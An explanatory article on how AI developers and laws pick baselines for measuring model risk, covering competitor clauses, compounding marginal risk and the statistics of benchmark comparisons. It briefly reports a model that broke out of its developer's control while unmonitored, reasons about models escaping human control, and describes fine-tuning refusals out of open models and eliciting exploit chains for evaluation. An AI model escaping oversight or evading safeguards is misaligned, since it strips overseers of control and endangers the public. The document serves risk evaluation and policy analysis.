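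Those two comparisons can give different results. If research without AI tools would have slowed to a threefold gain a year, but AI keeps it at ninefold, progress is twice as fast as it would be without the tools but no faster than in the past. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed in a case like this, since the trend might continue rather than accelerate. That makes sense for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it also means AI could account for half the pace of progress without crossing it.

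OpenAI uses 2024 as its reference year. A model reaches its lower threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The higher threshold requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a model that delivers a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Google refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number.

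### Rivals come in at a later stage

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a fixed baseline, such as 2021 in OpenAI's framework, only to help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Competitors' models can still affect what each company does next.

When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A separate clause lets the company relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released such a model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

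The requirement to stay more protective than a rival does little to constrain OpenAI when the rival's safeguards are weak. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and the rival's stop 50%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective, although nearly ten times as many harmful requests would get through. So most of the protection comes from the condition that overall risk not increase meaningfully, and the framework doesn't define "meaningful".

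Google considers what other public models can do when it judges whether a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker protection against model theft if comparable public models have weaker security.

Anthropic allows the same argument but attaches more requirements to it. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry and decides to go ahead partly because its own share is small, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how much this comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to press for regulation.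 If the comparison plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (trustees who help govern the company) must approve the decision. Otherwise, the chief executive and one designated safety officer can approve it. Anthropic itself decides whether the comparison played a major role.

These clauses have mostly grown broader. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could do so if a rival had passed, or would soon pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had no such clause until April 2025. In February 2025, Google added a sentence making its adoption of the safeguards depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed the sentence that September but kept the comparisons with other public models.

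### What the laws compare with

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, doesn't count information from a model towards catastrophic risk if the public can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A company therefore can't claim this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same information. This baseline is close to Google's, since it grows as the internet grows but leaves out AI models.

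The exclusion covers information, but a model can do more than provide information. If it works out from someone's description why their experiment failed, the answer might not be on any web page, even if every fact behind it is public. The line between public information and model output is also becoming less clear, because AI models write a growing share of the web.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets a developer do less testing and reporting on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model to make that claim, so it will usually choose one of its own. This comparison is stricter than the competitor clauses in company frameworks, which allow a company to point to a model whose risks nobody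 has accepted.

The Code is less clear about competitors' unsafe models. According to Williams and colleagues, companies seem free to compare themselves with open models when they decide how well to protect a model against theft, but it is uncertain whether they may do so when choosing safeguards against harmful use. Regulators may have to settle this. Much of the regulation grew out of the companies' own frameworks, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out, so ambiguity about baselines in those frameworks could easily carry over into law. (GovAI is the research centre in London where Williams and colleagues work.)

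### The case for counting rivals' models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers succeed at some task 1% of the time with ordinary tools and 3% of the time with an unprotected AI model. A rival has released such a model, and every attacker would use it if necessary. A second company spends heavily to protect its own equally capable model. The safeguards leave the attackers' success rate at 3%, and the money might have done more good elsewhere.

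A fixed baseline hides this, because every new model shows the same two-point increase over it, including models that change nothing. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a fixed standard could hold back a developer whose competitors keep weaker safeguards. Fixed baselines also become less informative with age. Once every leading model gives novices far more help than the tools of 2021, the comparison no longer shows which new release deserves attention. A comparison with old tools also leaves out any later improvement in defences.

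So a moving baseline can be right for deciding whether a particular safeguard is worthwhile. But the example assumed that every attacker would switch to the rival's model. Williams and colleagues list the conditions under which lowering safeguards would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them and be able to switch to it easily, and Williams and colleagues consider both conditions questionable. Having two unprotected models must also be no more useful than having one, which they think is unlikely because different models have different strengths.

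Now suppose that only 80% of attackers would find and use the rival's model, while the rest would use the second company's better-known product. If the second company protects its product, the average success rate is 2.6% (0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 1%). If it removes the protection, the rate rises to 3%. If those 80% can also combine the two models and reach 4%, the rate rises to 3.8%, almost 50% higher than with the protection. To show that it isn't meaningfully increasing the risk, a company would need to know how attackers choose their tools, and it rarely has good data on that.

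Other kinds of harm fit the argument even less well. If a model gives some users bad medical advice or encourages them to harm themselves, the damage grows with the number of users, whatever rivals do. Risks from models acting on their own can add up too. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and two escaped models could make each other harder to stop. Similarly, Google's framework lists rivals' models as a consideration in deciding whether to release a model that could be misused, but not one that could automate AI research.

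### Checking a rival's model

Even for misuse, Williams and colleagues explain that a company has to verify three things before it can safely relax its safeguards: that the rival's model has crossed the capability threshold, that the rival's model lacks equivalent safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. If a company gets each of these right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%).

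Companies struggle with the first step even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke out, because it had underestimated what the model could do. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely only on published scores, which marketing can exaggerate.

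The second step is even harder. A company may keep some safeguards secret, and an outsider who tests a model's answers won't see the safeguards that don't show up in them. Two companies can also get the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues argue that companies don't seem to have rigorous ways to measure how well their own safeguards work, so they can hardly be confident about another company's. Competitive pressure could also lead them to overrate their own safeguards and underrate a rival's.

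OpenAI has treated its own models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. This is a good rule, because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards. But a careful company could go wrong by applying the same rule to a rival's model. Assuming that the rival's model has crossed the threshold gives the company a reason to relax its own safeguards, so a mistake makes people less safe. Doubt about whether a rival's model has crossed the threshold should therefore count against relaxing safeguards.

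A competitor clause is easiest to defend when the rival's model is open-weight. The company can test such a model directly and can usually remove its safeguards, which makes the first two steps much simpler. The third step is still difficult, because running an open model takes equipment and skill, and some attackers would rather use a familiar commercial product.

### How small increases accumulate

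Even if every company measured without error, risk could compound across releases. If each release added 10% to the risk left by the one before, ten releases would multiply the risk by 2.6 (1.1¹⁰ = 2.59). Six companies that each released two such models a year would reach that level in about ten months.

Suppose a company must stop if a release raises the risk by more than 15%. If each release raises it by less than that over the previous one, but the first two together raise it by more, the company has to stop at the second release if it compares each release with the starting point, but never has to stop if it compares each with the previous one.

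*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute rather than relative terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. In this example, a limit of 15 points per release would stop the sixth release, which adds 16 points. That is better than never stopping a release, but the total has already reached 161 by then.

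Small increases in risk that accumulate are also hard to detect with ordinary trials. If the risk rises because novices get better at some task, and 20% of them succeed at first, a 10% relative increase raises the success rate to 22%. A trial would need about 6,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. After ten such increases the success rate is 52%, and a trial with fewer than 40 people per group would usually detect the difference from the original 20%. A company could therefore run a reasonably large trial before every release and find no significant change each time, even though the success rate more than doubled over the whole series.

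Jide Alaga and Michael Chen argue in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* that if developers compare each model with the riskiest ones already available, every model can look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as a baseline could make total risk grow exponentially, as it does in this calculation, and calls the practice a "slippery slope" for companies that compare each open-weight release with their last.

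The 2.6 figure depends on increases compounding. If each release instead added 10% of the original risk, ten releases would double it. Models that only matched the best one already available might add almost nothing. Success rates also can't rise above 100%, so growth has to slow eventually. Comparing each model only with the last is still a problem, because even adding 10% of the original risk each time would double it after ten releases without any of them breaking the rule.

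Besides the danger of a gradual rise, Williams and colleagues describe a sudden fall in standards. If one company drops its safeguards and its competitors cite its model as their new baseline, the least careful developer has in effect set the rules for everyone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises the question of whether companies may count models they merely expect from competitors in the baseline. If they may, each company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

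### If everyone else carries on

Anthropic replies that total risk depends on all developers, and a company can't control the others. It argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safeguards while the rest continue without strong protection, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. According to GovAI, Anthropic had earlier committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, notes that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

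A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, began by assuming that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. A reader replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone. They are equally likely to build one first, and the first system has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), so the chance of catastrophe is 89.28% (0.992 × 0.9).

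The continuation of *marginal risk is bs* calculates that the risk would be 86.4% with two developers, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. The same is true of each of the three, so each can truthfully report a marginal risk of 2.88 points. Their contributions add up to less than 9 points, which leaves about 80 points of risk that no developer is held responsible for. Anthropic is right that one company stopping alone would remove little of the danger here, but that doesn't make what the companies are doing acceptable. An added 2.88-point chance of killing everyone is enormous by the standards of any other industry, and it looks small only beside the risk from the other two developers.

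In the same example, a careful developer can lower the total risk by competing. If one of the three has a 50% chance of making its system safe, and the other two are less careful, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 76%. If the careful developer drops out, that chance rises to 86.4%. Its participation lowers the risk only if its chance of making its system safe is above about 19%, nearly twice that of each rival.

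The weak point in the collective-action argument is that every company can believe it is the careful one, and companies are poor judges of rivals' safeguards. An extra competitor may also make the others hurry, and a company that stops may make an agreement easier to reach, but the calculation treats other developers' behaviour as fixed. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as allowing for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If several companies reason this way, each treats as unavoidable risks that the others could choose to avoid.

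Anthropic has tried to limit the problem with commitments that depend on what competitors do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model it is developing, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can. Both commitments are worth having, but their conditions are hard to meet. The second requires strong evidence about every competitor, so it doesn't apply if even one of them is careless. Anthropic sets no comparable standard of evidence for citing rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to go ahead. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops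 and careless ones continue, hasn't yet arisen.

Developers could avoid much of the dispute by reporting results against both baselines. This takes only one trial with three groups: one using ordinary tools and no AI, one using the best public model, and one using the new model. A company can then use the moving baseline to help decide which safeguards are worth adopting, and the fixed one to limit how far the total may rise.

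Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation requires a limit on total risk, and none of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gives a figure for one. Developers also have to prepare early, because nobody can recall open weights after release.

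## Tests that compare a model with other models or with experts

To apply one of these baselines, a company usually starts with the cheapest kind of test, in which the new model and the reference answer the same questions, without recruiting any novices.

### Running a side-by-side test

The tester gives both models the same questions, instructions, tools and budget. The same grader marks all the answers, ideally without knowing which model wrote each one. The tester then compares the two models' results question by question.

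Suppose there are 200 questions. Both models get 100 right and both get 52 wrong. The new model alone is right on 30, and the reference model alone on 18. The new model scores 65% and the reference 59%, a gap of 6 points. Questions on which the models agree cancel out of the gap, so its uncertainty comes mainly from the 48 on which they differ. With b = 30, c = 18 and n = 200,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n = √47.28 ÷ 200 ≈ 3.4 points

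The 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 12.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good, each of the 48 questions would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about 11% of the time.

A tester who ignored the pairing and compared the two totals would get a standard error of 4.8 points, so pairing helps about as much as doubling the number of questions. Even with pairing, a tester would need roughly 500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points. Several of the hazard tests below have about 100 or fewer.

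That standard error applies to questions the models haven't been given. If each model always gives the same answers when the test is repeated, the gap on these 200 questions is exactly 6 points. According to Executive Gov, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general, and the two need different calculations. For hazards, the general figure matters more because someone planning an attack won't ask only the test's questions.

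*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks. One test, ExploitBench, has a model try to turn known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Vonk, 2026, *Open weights, no brakes*). The gap is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 if every attempt is independent. The attempts probably aren't independent, because ExploitBench has only 41 flaws and the 410 attempts look like ten at each. An analyst should average the attempts at each flaw, then compare the 41 pairs of averages.

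On another test, which had 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Mythos Preview 6%, and GLM-5.3's predecessor zero. Vonk reports that Anthropic took the rise from zero as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. If each model tried each task once, the rise is weak evidence, because two equally good models that solved four tasks between them would split four to none, in either direction, one time in eight. Anthropic had better evidence from a session in which one of its researchers got GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combine them into a working attack, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention.

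### OpenAI's study of its open-weight model

OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers had usually checked such models by measuring how often they refused harmful requests, but anyone who downloads a model can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss further before testing it, so that it stopped refusing and became as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing power but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

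In biology, they compared the result with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently runs on DeepSeek's R1, to see how much web browsing might add to an open model. Their closed reference model was a version of OpenAI's o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

| Biology test | Further-trained gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
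|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | Level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers on biological threats | Within noise of all three | Worse |
| Problems with unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | Significantly better | Worse |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About the same |

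The cybersecurity tests used only o3 as a reference, and every version of gpt-oss scored below it. On simulated networks, all the models scored zero unless they had hints.

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested on the model's absolute capability and on the marginal risk of releasing it. Even after the extra training, gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. On most of the biology tests, some open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released, so an attacker would gain little from having gpt-oss as well. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the added risk was small and said the results contributed to the decision to release.

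The marginal part depends on how one reads "some open model", because a different model came closest on different tests. Using the best open score on each test is fair in that an attacker can download all the models, but the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three equally good models each have a standard error of 3 points, the highest of their scores will on average be about 2.5 points above their true level, which makes a new model look as if it adds less than it does. However, OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, which has the opposite effect of making that model look as if it adds more.

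Even without the extra training, gpt-oss did significantly better than the existing open models on TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with PhDs wrote its questions from procedures they had used themselves and that aren't available online, so a model can't answer them by remembering a web page. "Little beyond existing open models" is a reasonable summary of the whole set of tests, but it understates what gpt-oss added on the test that best excludes memorised answers.

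The references also went out of date during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. Small increases in risk can accumulate across open releases, so Wallace and colleagues recommended weighing absolute risk as well.

A further comparison, with o4-mini, tested whether removing training data had reduced gpt-oss's knowledge of biology. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets by about half before training gpt-oss, but not before training o4-mini, which performs about as well on general tests. If the cut had removed much knowledge, o4-mini should have done better in biology, but it didn't. This result is only suggestive because the models also differ in other ways. A copy of gpt-oss trained on the full data would have been a better reference, but very expensive to train.

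### Chinese models against American ones

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, compares leading Chinese models with American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, and about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

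CAISI downloads the open models and runs them on its own servers. It gives every model the same agent software and budget on most tasks that involve taking actions. For the capability tests, it uses versions of the American models with their outer safety filters switched off, so that blocked requests don't hide ability. To check its set-up, it reproduces some of the developer's published scores.

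It then fits a single capability scale, much as Ho and colleagues did, but assumes the same steepness for every question. A gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The eight-month figure depends on which tests are included. On the tests that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked level with models about two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 on three mathematics tests and one science test, but it scored 44% to Opus's 60% on a software test and 32% to Opus's 46% on a set of hacking challenges. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and had kept the software test private, so its figure is more credible than DeepSeek's.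 But CAISI's figure still depends partly on its decision to give five fields equal weight. An evaluator who cared only about mathematics and science would have found the two models about equal.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 in July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested its cyber abilities. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) instead gives 32% as its score on ExploitBench, where CAISI gives credit for partial progress. If only the most severe kind of working attack counts, Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws, while the best models averaged 20. The leading models' advantage is therefore a little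 over twofold if partial attacks are useful to an attacker, and far larger if they are not.

A model's score on a benchmark can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench when CAISI counted partial progress, but 14% when Anthropic counted only complete attacks.

The two institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and two of the strongest American models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 45%. The network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these rates would not apply to a real company.

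Old reference scores can mislead even when they come from the same tester. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on ExploitBench in early July and 24% in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later. Reusing the earlier score would have increased Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 from 8 points to 11.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In December it was still the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of evaluations. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts it level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A company whose moving baseline includes open-weight models would now have to compare its own model with GLM-5.3. A model that added a lot to what attackers could download in July might have added little if released in September.

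### Experts as the baseline

The best-known comparison with specialists is the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025), which asks how to fix problems in virology experiments. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions tailored to their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored about 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists. DeepSeek-R1, released at the start of that year, scored 38.6%, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by an American think tank. Leading models are much stronger now, so we no longer learn much about any one of them by finding that it beats the average virologist on this test.

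Specialists answer only a fifth of the questions in their own field correctly, probably largely because of the format. Each question lists several statements, and the solver has to pick out all the true ones and no others. If there are five statements, an expert who judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently, gets the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵). A model that judges each correctly 85% of the time scores 44%, almost twice as high, although it is only 10 points better on each statement. The result isn't wrong, but describing it as "twice the score of an expert" may exaggerate the difference in knowledge.

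Many of the original questions include laboratory photographs. Because gpt-oss doesn't read images, Wallace and colleagues used the 101 questions that work as text alone. The experts' 22% is for the full test, so a tester would need the experts' average on those 101 questions to compare a text-only model with virologists.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 published human baselines against a checklist. One of their basic requirements is that the people and the model answer the same questions. They also want testers to define the group of people they are comparing the model with, recruit enough of them, and give them instructions and conditions comparable to the model's. They say testers should report the uncertainty in both the human and model scores, and document how they obtained the human score.

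Uncertainty in the human score is easy to underestimate. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues gave 52 questions to 12 biologists, each with a PhD and at least a year of laboratory work. They set the bar at the 80th percentile of the biologists' scores, which is close to the third-best score. Even if the 12 were a random sample of qualified biologists, the third-best could plausibly be anywhere from the 52nd to the 95th percentile of the profession. A model that passes the bar might be slightly better than a typical biologist or better than almost all of them, and adding questions wouldn't show which.

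"Expert level" also refers to different statistics on different tests. In the same study it is the 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench and ProtocolQA, and the average on the virology test. On the multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how it is the experts' most common answer to each question, which was right 80% of the time. Pooling answers like this sets a much higher bar than a single person does. If 11 experts each get a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time. A model that scores 70% would do better than the average expert but worse than the panel. The average expert is probably the more useful bar for a threshold about novices, because a novice who could ask one competent specialist would already be much better off. The panel is the better comparison for a threshold about well-funded teams, since a state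 programme can assemble one.

### From a ranking to a person's success

A well-run side-by-side test can show which model answers more questions correctly, but not whether a person would get further with that model. Suppose two models both score 65%, but on the questions they miss, one answers "I don't know" and the other gives a made-up answer. Their scores don't reflect that a novice who follows the made-up answers loses weeks. Wallace and colleagues list false answers and ease of use among the factors their scores leave out, and most of their biology questions are harmless substitutes for the steps they worry about.

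Test scores are more direct evidence of real-world outcomes in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that builds a working attack on test software has done a version of the dangerous thing, whereas someone would still have to use a correct answer about a failed experiment in a laboratory. Rankings should therefore count for more in decisions about cyber thresholds. In both fields, outsiders often can't check the rankings because companies rely heavily on private tests, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out. CAISI adds that evaluators often don't state precisely what they measured. Methods for directly measuring how much people gain from using a model are still being developed, and NIST is accepting comments on a draft guide, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, until 22 February 2027.

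### When scores reach the ceiling

Saturation makes even a ranking unreliable. These scores, in per cent, come from CAISI's report on GLM-5.2:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 | 3.7 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 4.6 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 31.2 |
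| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 35.8 |

GLM-5.2 scores higher than Mythos Preview on the mathematics test but less than half as high on ExploitBench. The mathematics test has 58 questions, and the first and last models are about two questions apart. If the answer key were wrong on two questions, a mathematician who answered every question correctly would score 96.6% and rank below GLM-5.2. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so the prompt mattered more than the choice of model.

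Switching to odds makes the problem worse. On this test alone, going from 56 correct answers to 57 roughly doubles the odds of success, which adds about 120 points on CAISI's scale, while going from 29 to 30 adds only about 12. Pooling many tests reduces this effect, because the fitting procedure gives little weight to questions that nearly every model gets right.

A company that wants to show its new model adds nothing can pass a saturated test far too easily, because the old and new models both score 97% regardless of what the new one has learned. Scores at the floor also hide differences. Both gpt-oss and o3 scored zero on the simulated networks, which showed that neither could complete those attacks unaided, but not how far apart they were or how close either was to succeeding.

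When models saturate a test, testers can write harder questions, though models may soon saturate those too. Testers can also compare the cost of using each model to solve tasks that both can solve. CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, which have similar overall capability scores (800 and 749). Depending on the test, DeepSeek's model cost between 53% less and 41% more. Such differences would matter to an attacker who plans to make thousands of attempts.

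## How unequal testing effort distorts a comparison

Even on a test that is far from saturated, a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers worked to get good answers out of it. If they worked harder on one model than the other, the difference in scores can be larger or smaller than the difference in what the models know.

### How a lead can disappear

A model's score is its true ability minus its elicitation gap:

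score = ability − gap

Subtracting the reference model's score from the new model's gives:

observed difference = true difference − (new model's gap − reference model's gap)

Suppose the new model could score 70 and the reference model 60. The testers know the reference model well and miss only 5 points of its ability, but they miss 15 points of the new model's. Both models then score 55, which hides the new model's 10-point lead. If the testers had missed 20 points of the new model's ability, it would have looked 5 points worse than the reference model.

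Equal gaps cancel, so testers who only want the difference between two models don't have to find everything either model can do. That full search is necessary when testers compare a model with an absolute threshold. If both gaps are 15 points, the new model's measured lead of 10 points is correct, but it scores 55 instead of 70 and falls below a threshold of 65. Adding questions doesn't correct an error in either measurement, because it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong number. A gap can also be negative, meaning the score is too high, when testers adjust their prompts on the same questions they later report results on.

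"True ability" also needs a definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that there is always some way to improve a model's performance further, so it aims for the ability that a motivated attacker could draw out with comparable effort.

### Tools and scaffolds

Prompts alone can matter, as CAISI found on its mathematics tests. Models that carry out tasks also need a scaffold (or harness), the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and decides when to stop. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on everyday research tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 points and GPT-5.5's by 6. A tester who ran both models in the same scaffold could therefore have scored Opus as much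 as 28 points below its best result, but GPT-5.5 at most 6 points below its own.

The 28-point figure leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and falls to 14 if those runs count as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the effect. Among the Claude models at this level, the strongest gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, although Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on the scaffold.

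The scaffold's effect on coding scores varies across studies. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved success rates by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on one coding test in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Code gave the same model no advantage over METR's default scaffolds, probably because those were already good. A tester with a well-developed coding scaffold may not need the developer's, but that is little reason to trust a new scaffold in a new field.

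Developers have an incentive to publish their models' best results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that developers' own scores on a coding test were 2 to 4 points higher than the scores outsiders got from the same generation of models. A company that compares its own published score with an outsider's score for a rival's model therefore starts with an advantage of a few points.

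Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied how well rankings on 22 benchmarks would hold up under new conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of particular pairs of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99, but rankings of the models themselves scored only 0.15 to 0.84. With unlimited questions, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark can't exceed

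V ÷ (V + W ÷ n)

where V is the variance between models, W is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, one scaffold gives at most 0.5 and four give at most 0.8. On the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, even infinitely many questions would have added no more than about 0.10. A tester with money left over should often spend it on a second scaffold.

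### Attempts and computing time

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, gave six models much larger budgets than usual. They also tested splitting the larger budget across ten separate attempts.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Further gain from ten attempts |
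|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures rest on only 12 problems. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, so someone still has to recognise the right one. That is realistic for an attacker who can run each piece of code to see whether it works, but not for a novice who has ten conflicting explanations of a failed experiment and no comparable way to check them. Feedback also depends on someone knowing which answers are right. On Humanity's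 Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 when the testers told the models whether each answer was right.

Newer models generally gained more than older ones from longer attempts and less from extra attempts, so a tester can favor one generation by choosing which to allow. Even when models get the same budget, the gap between them can depend on its size. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this limit from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 at the frontier. The frontier's lead over that model therefore grew from about 80 minutes to about 10 hours, although as a ratio it grew only from 3 to 3.5.

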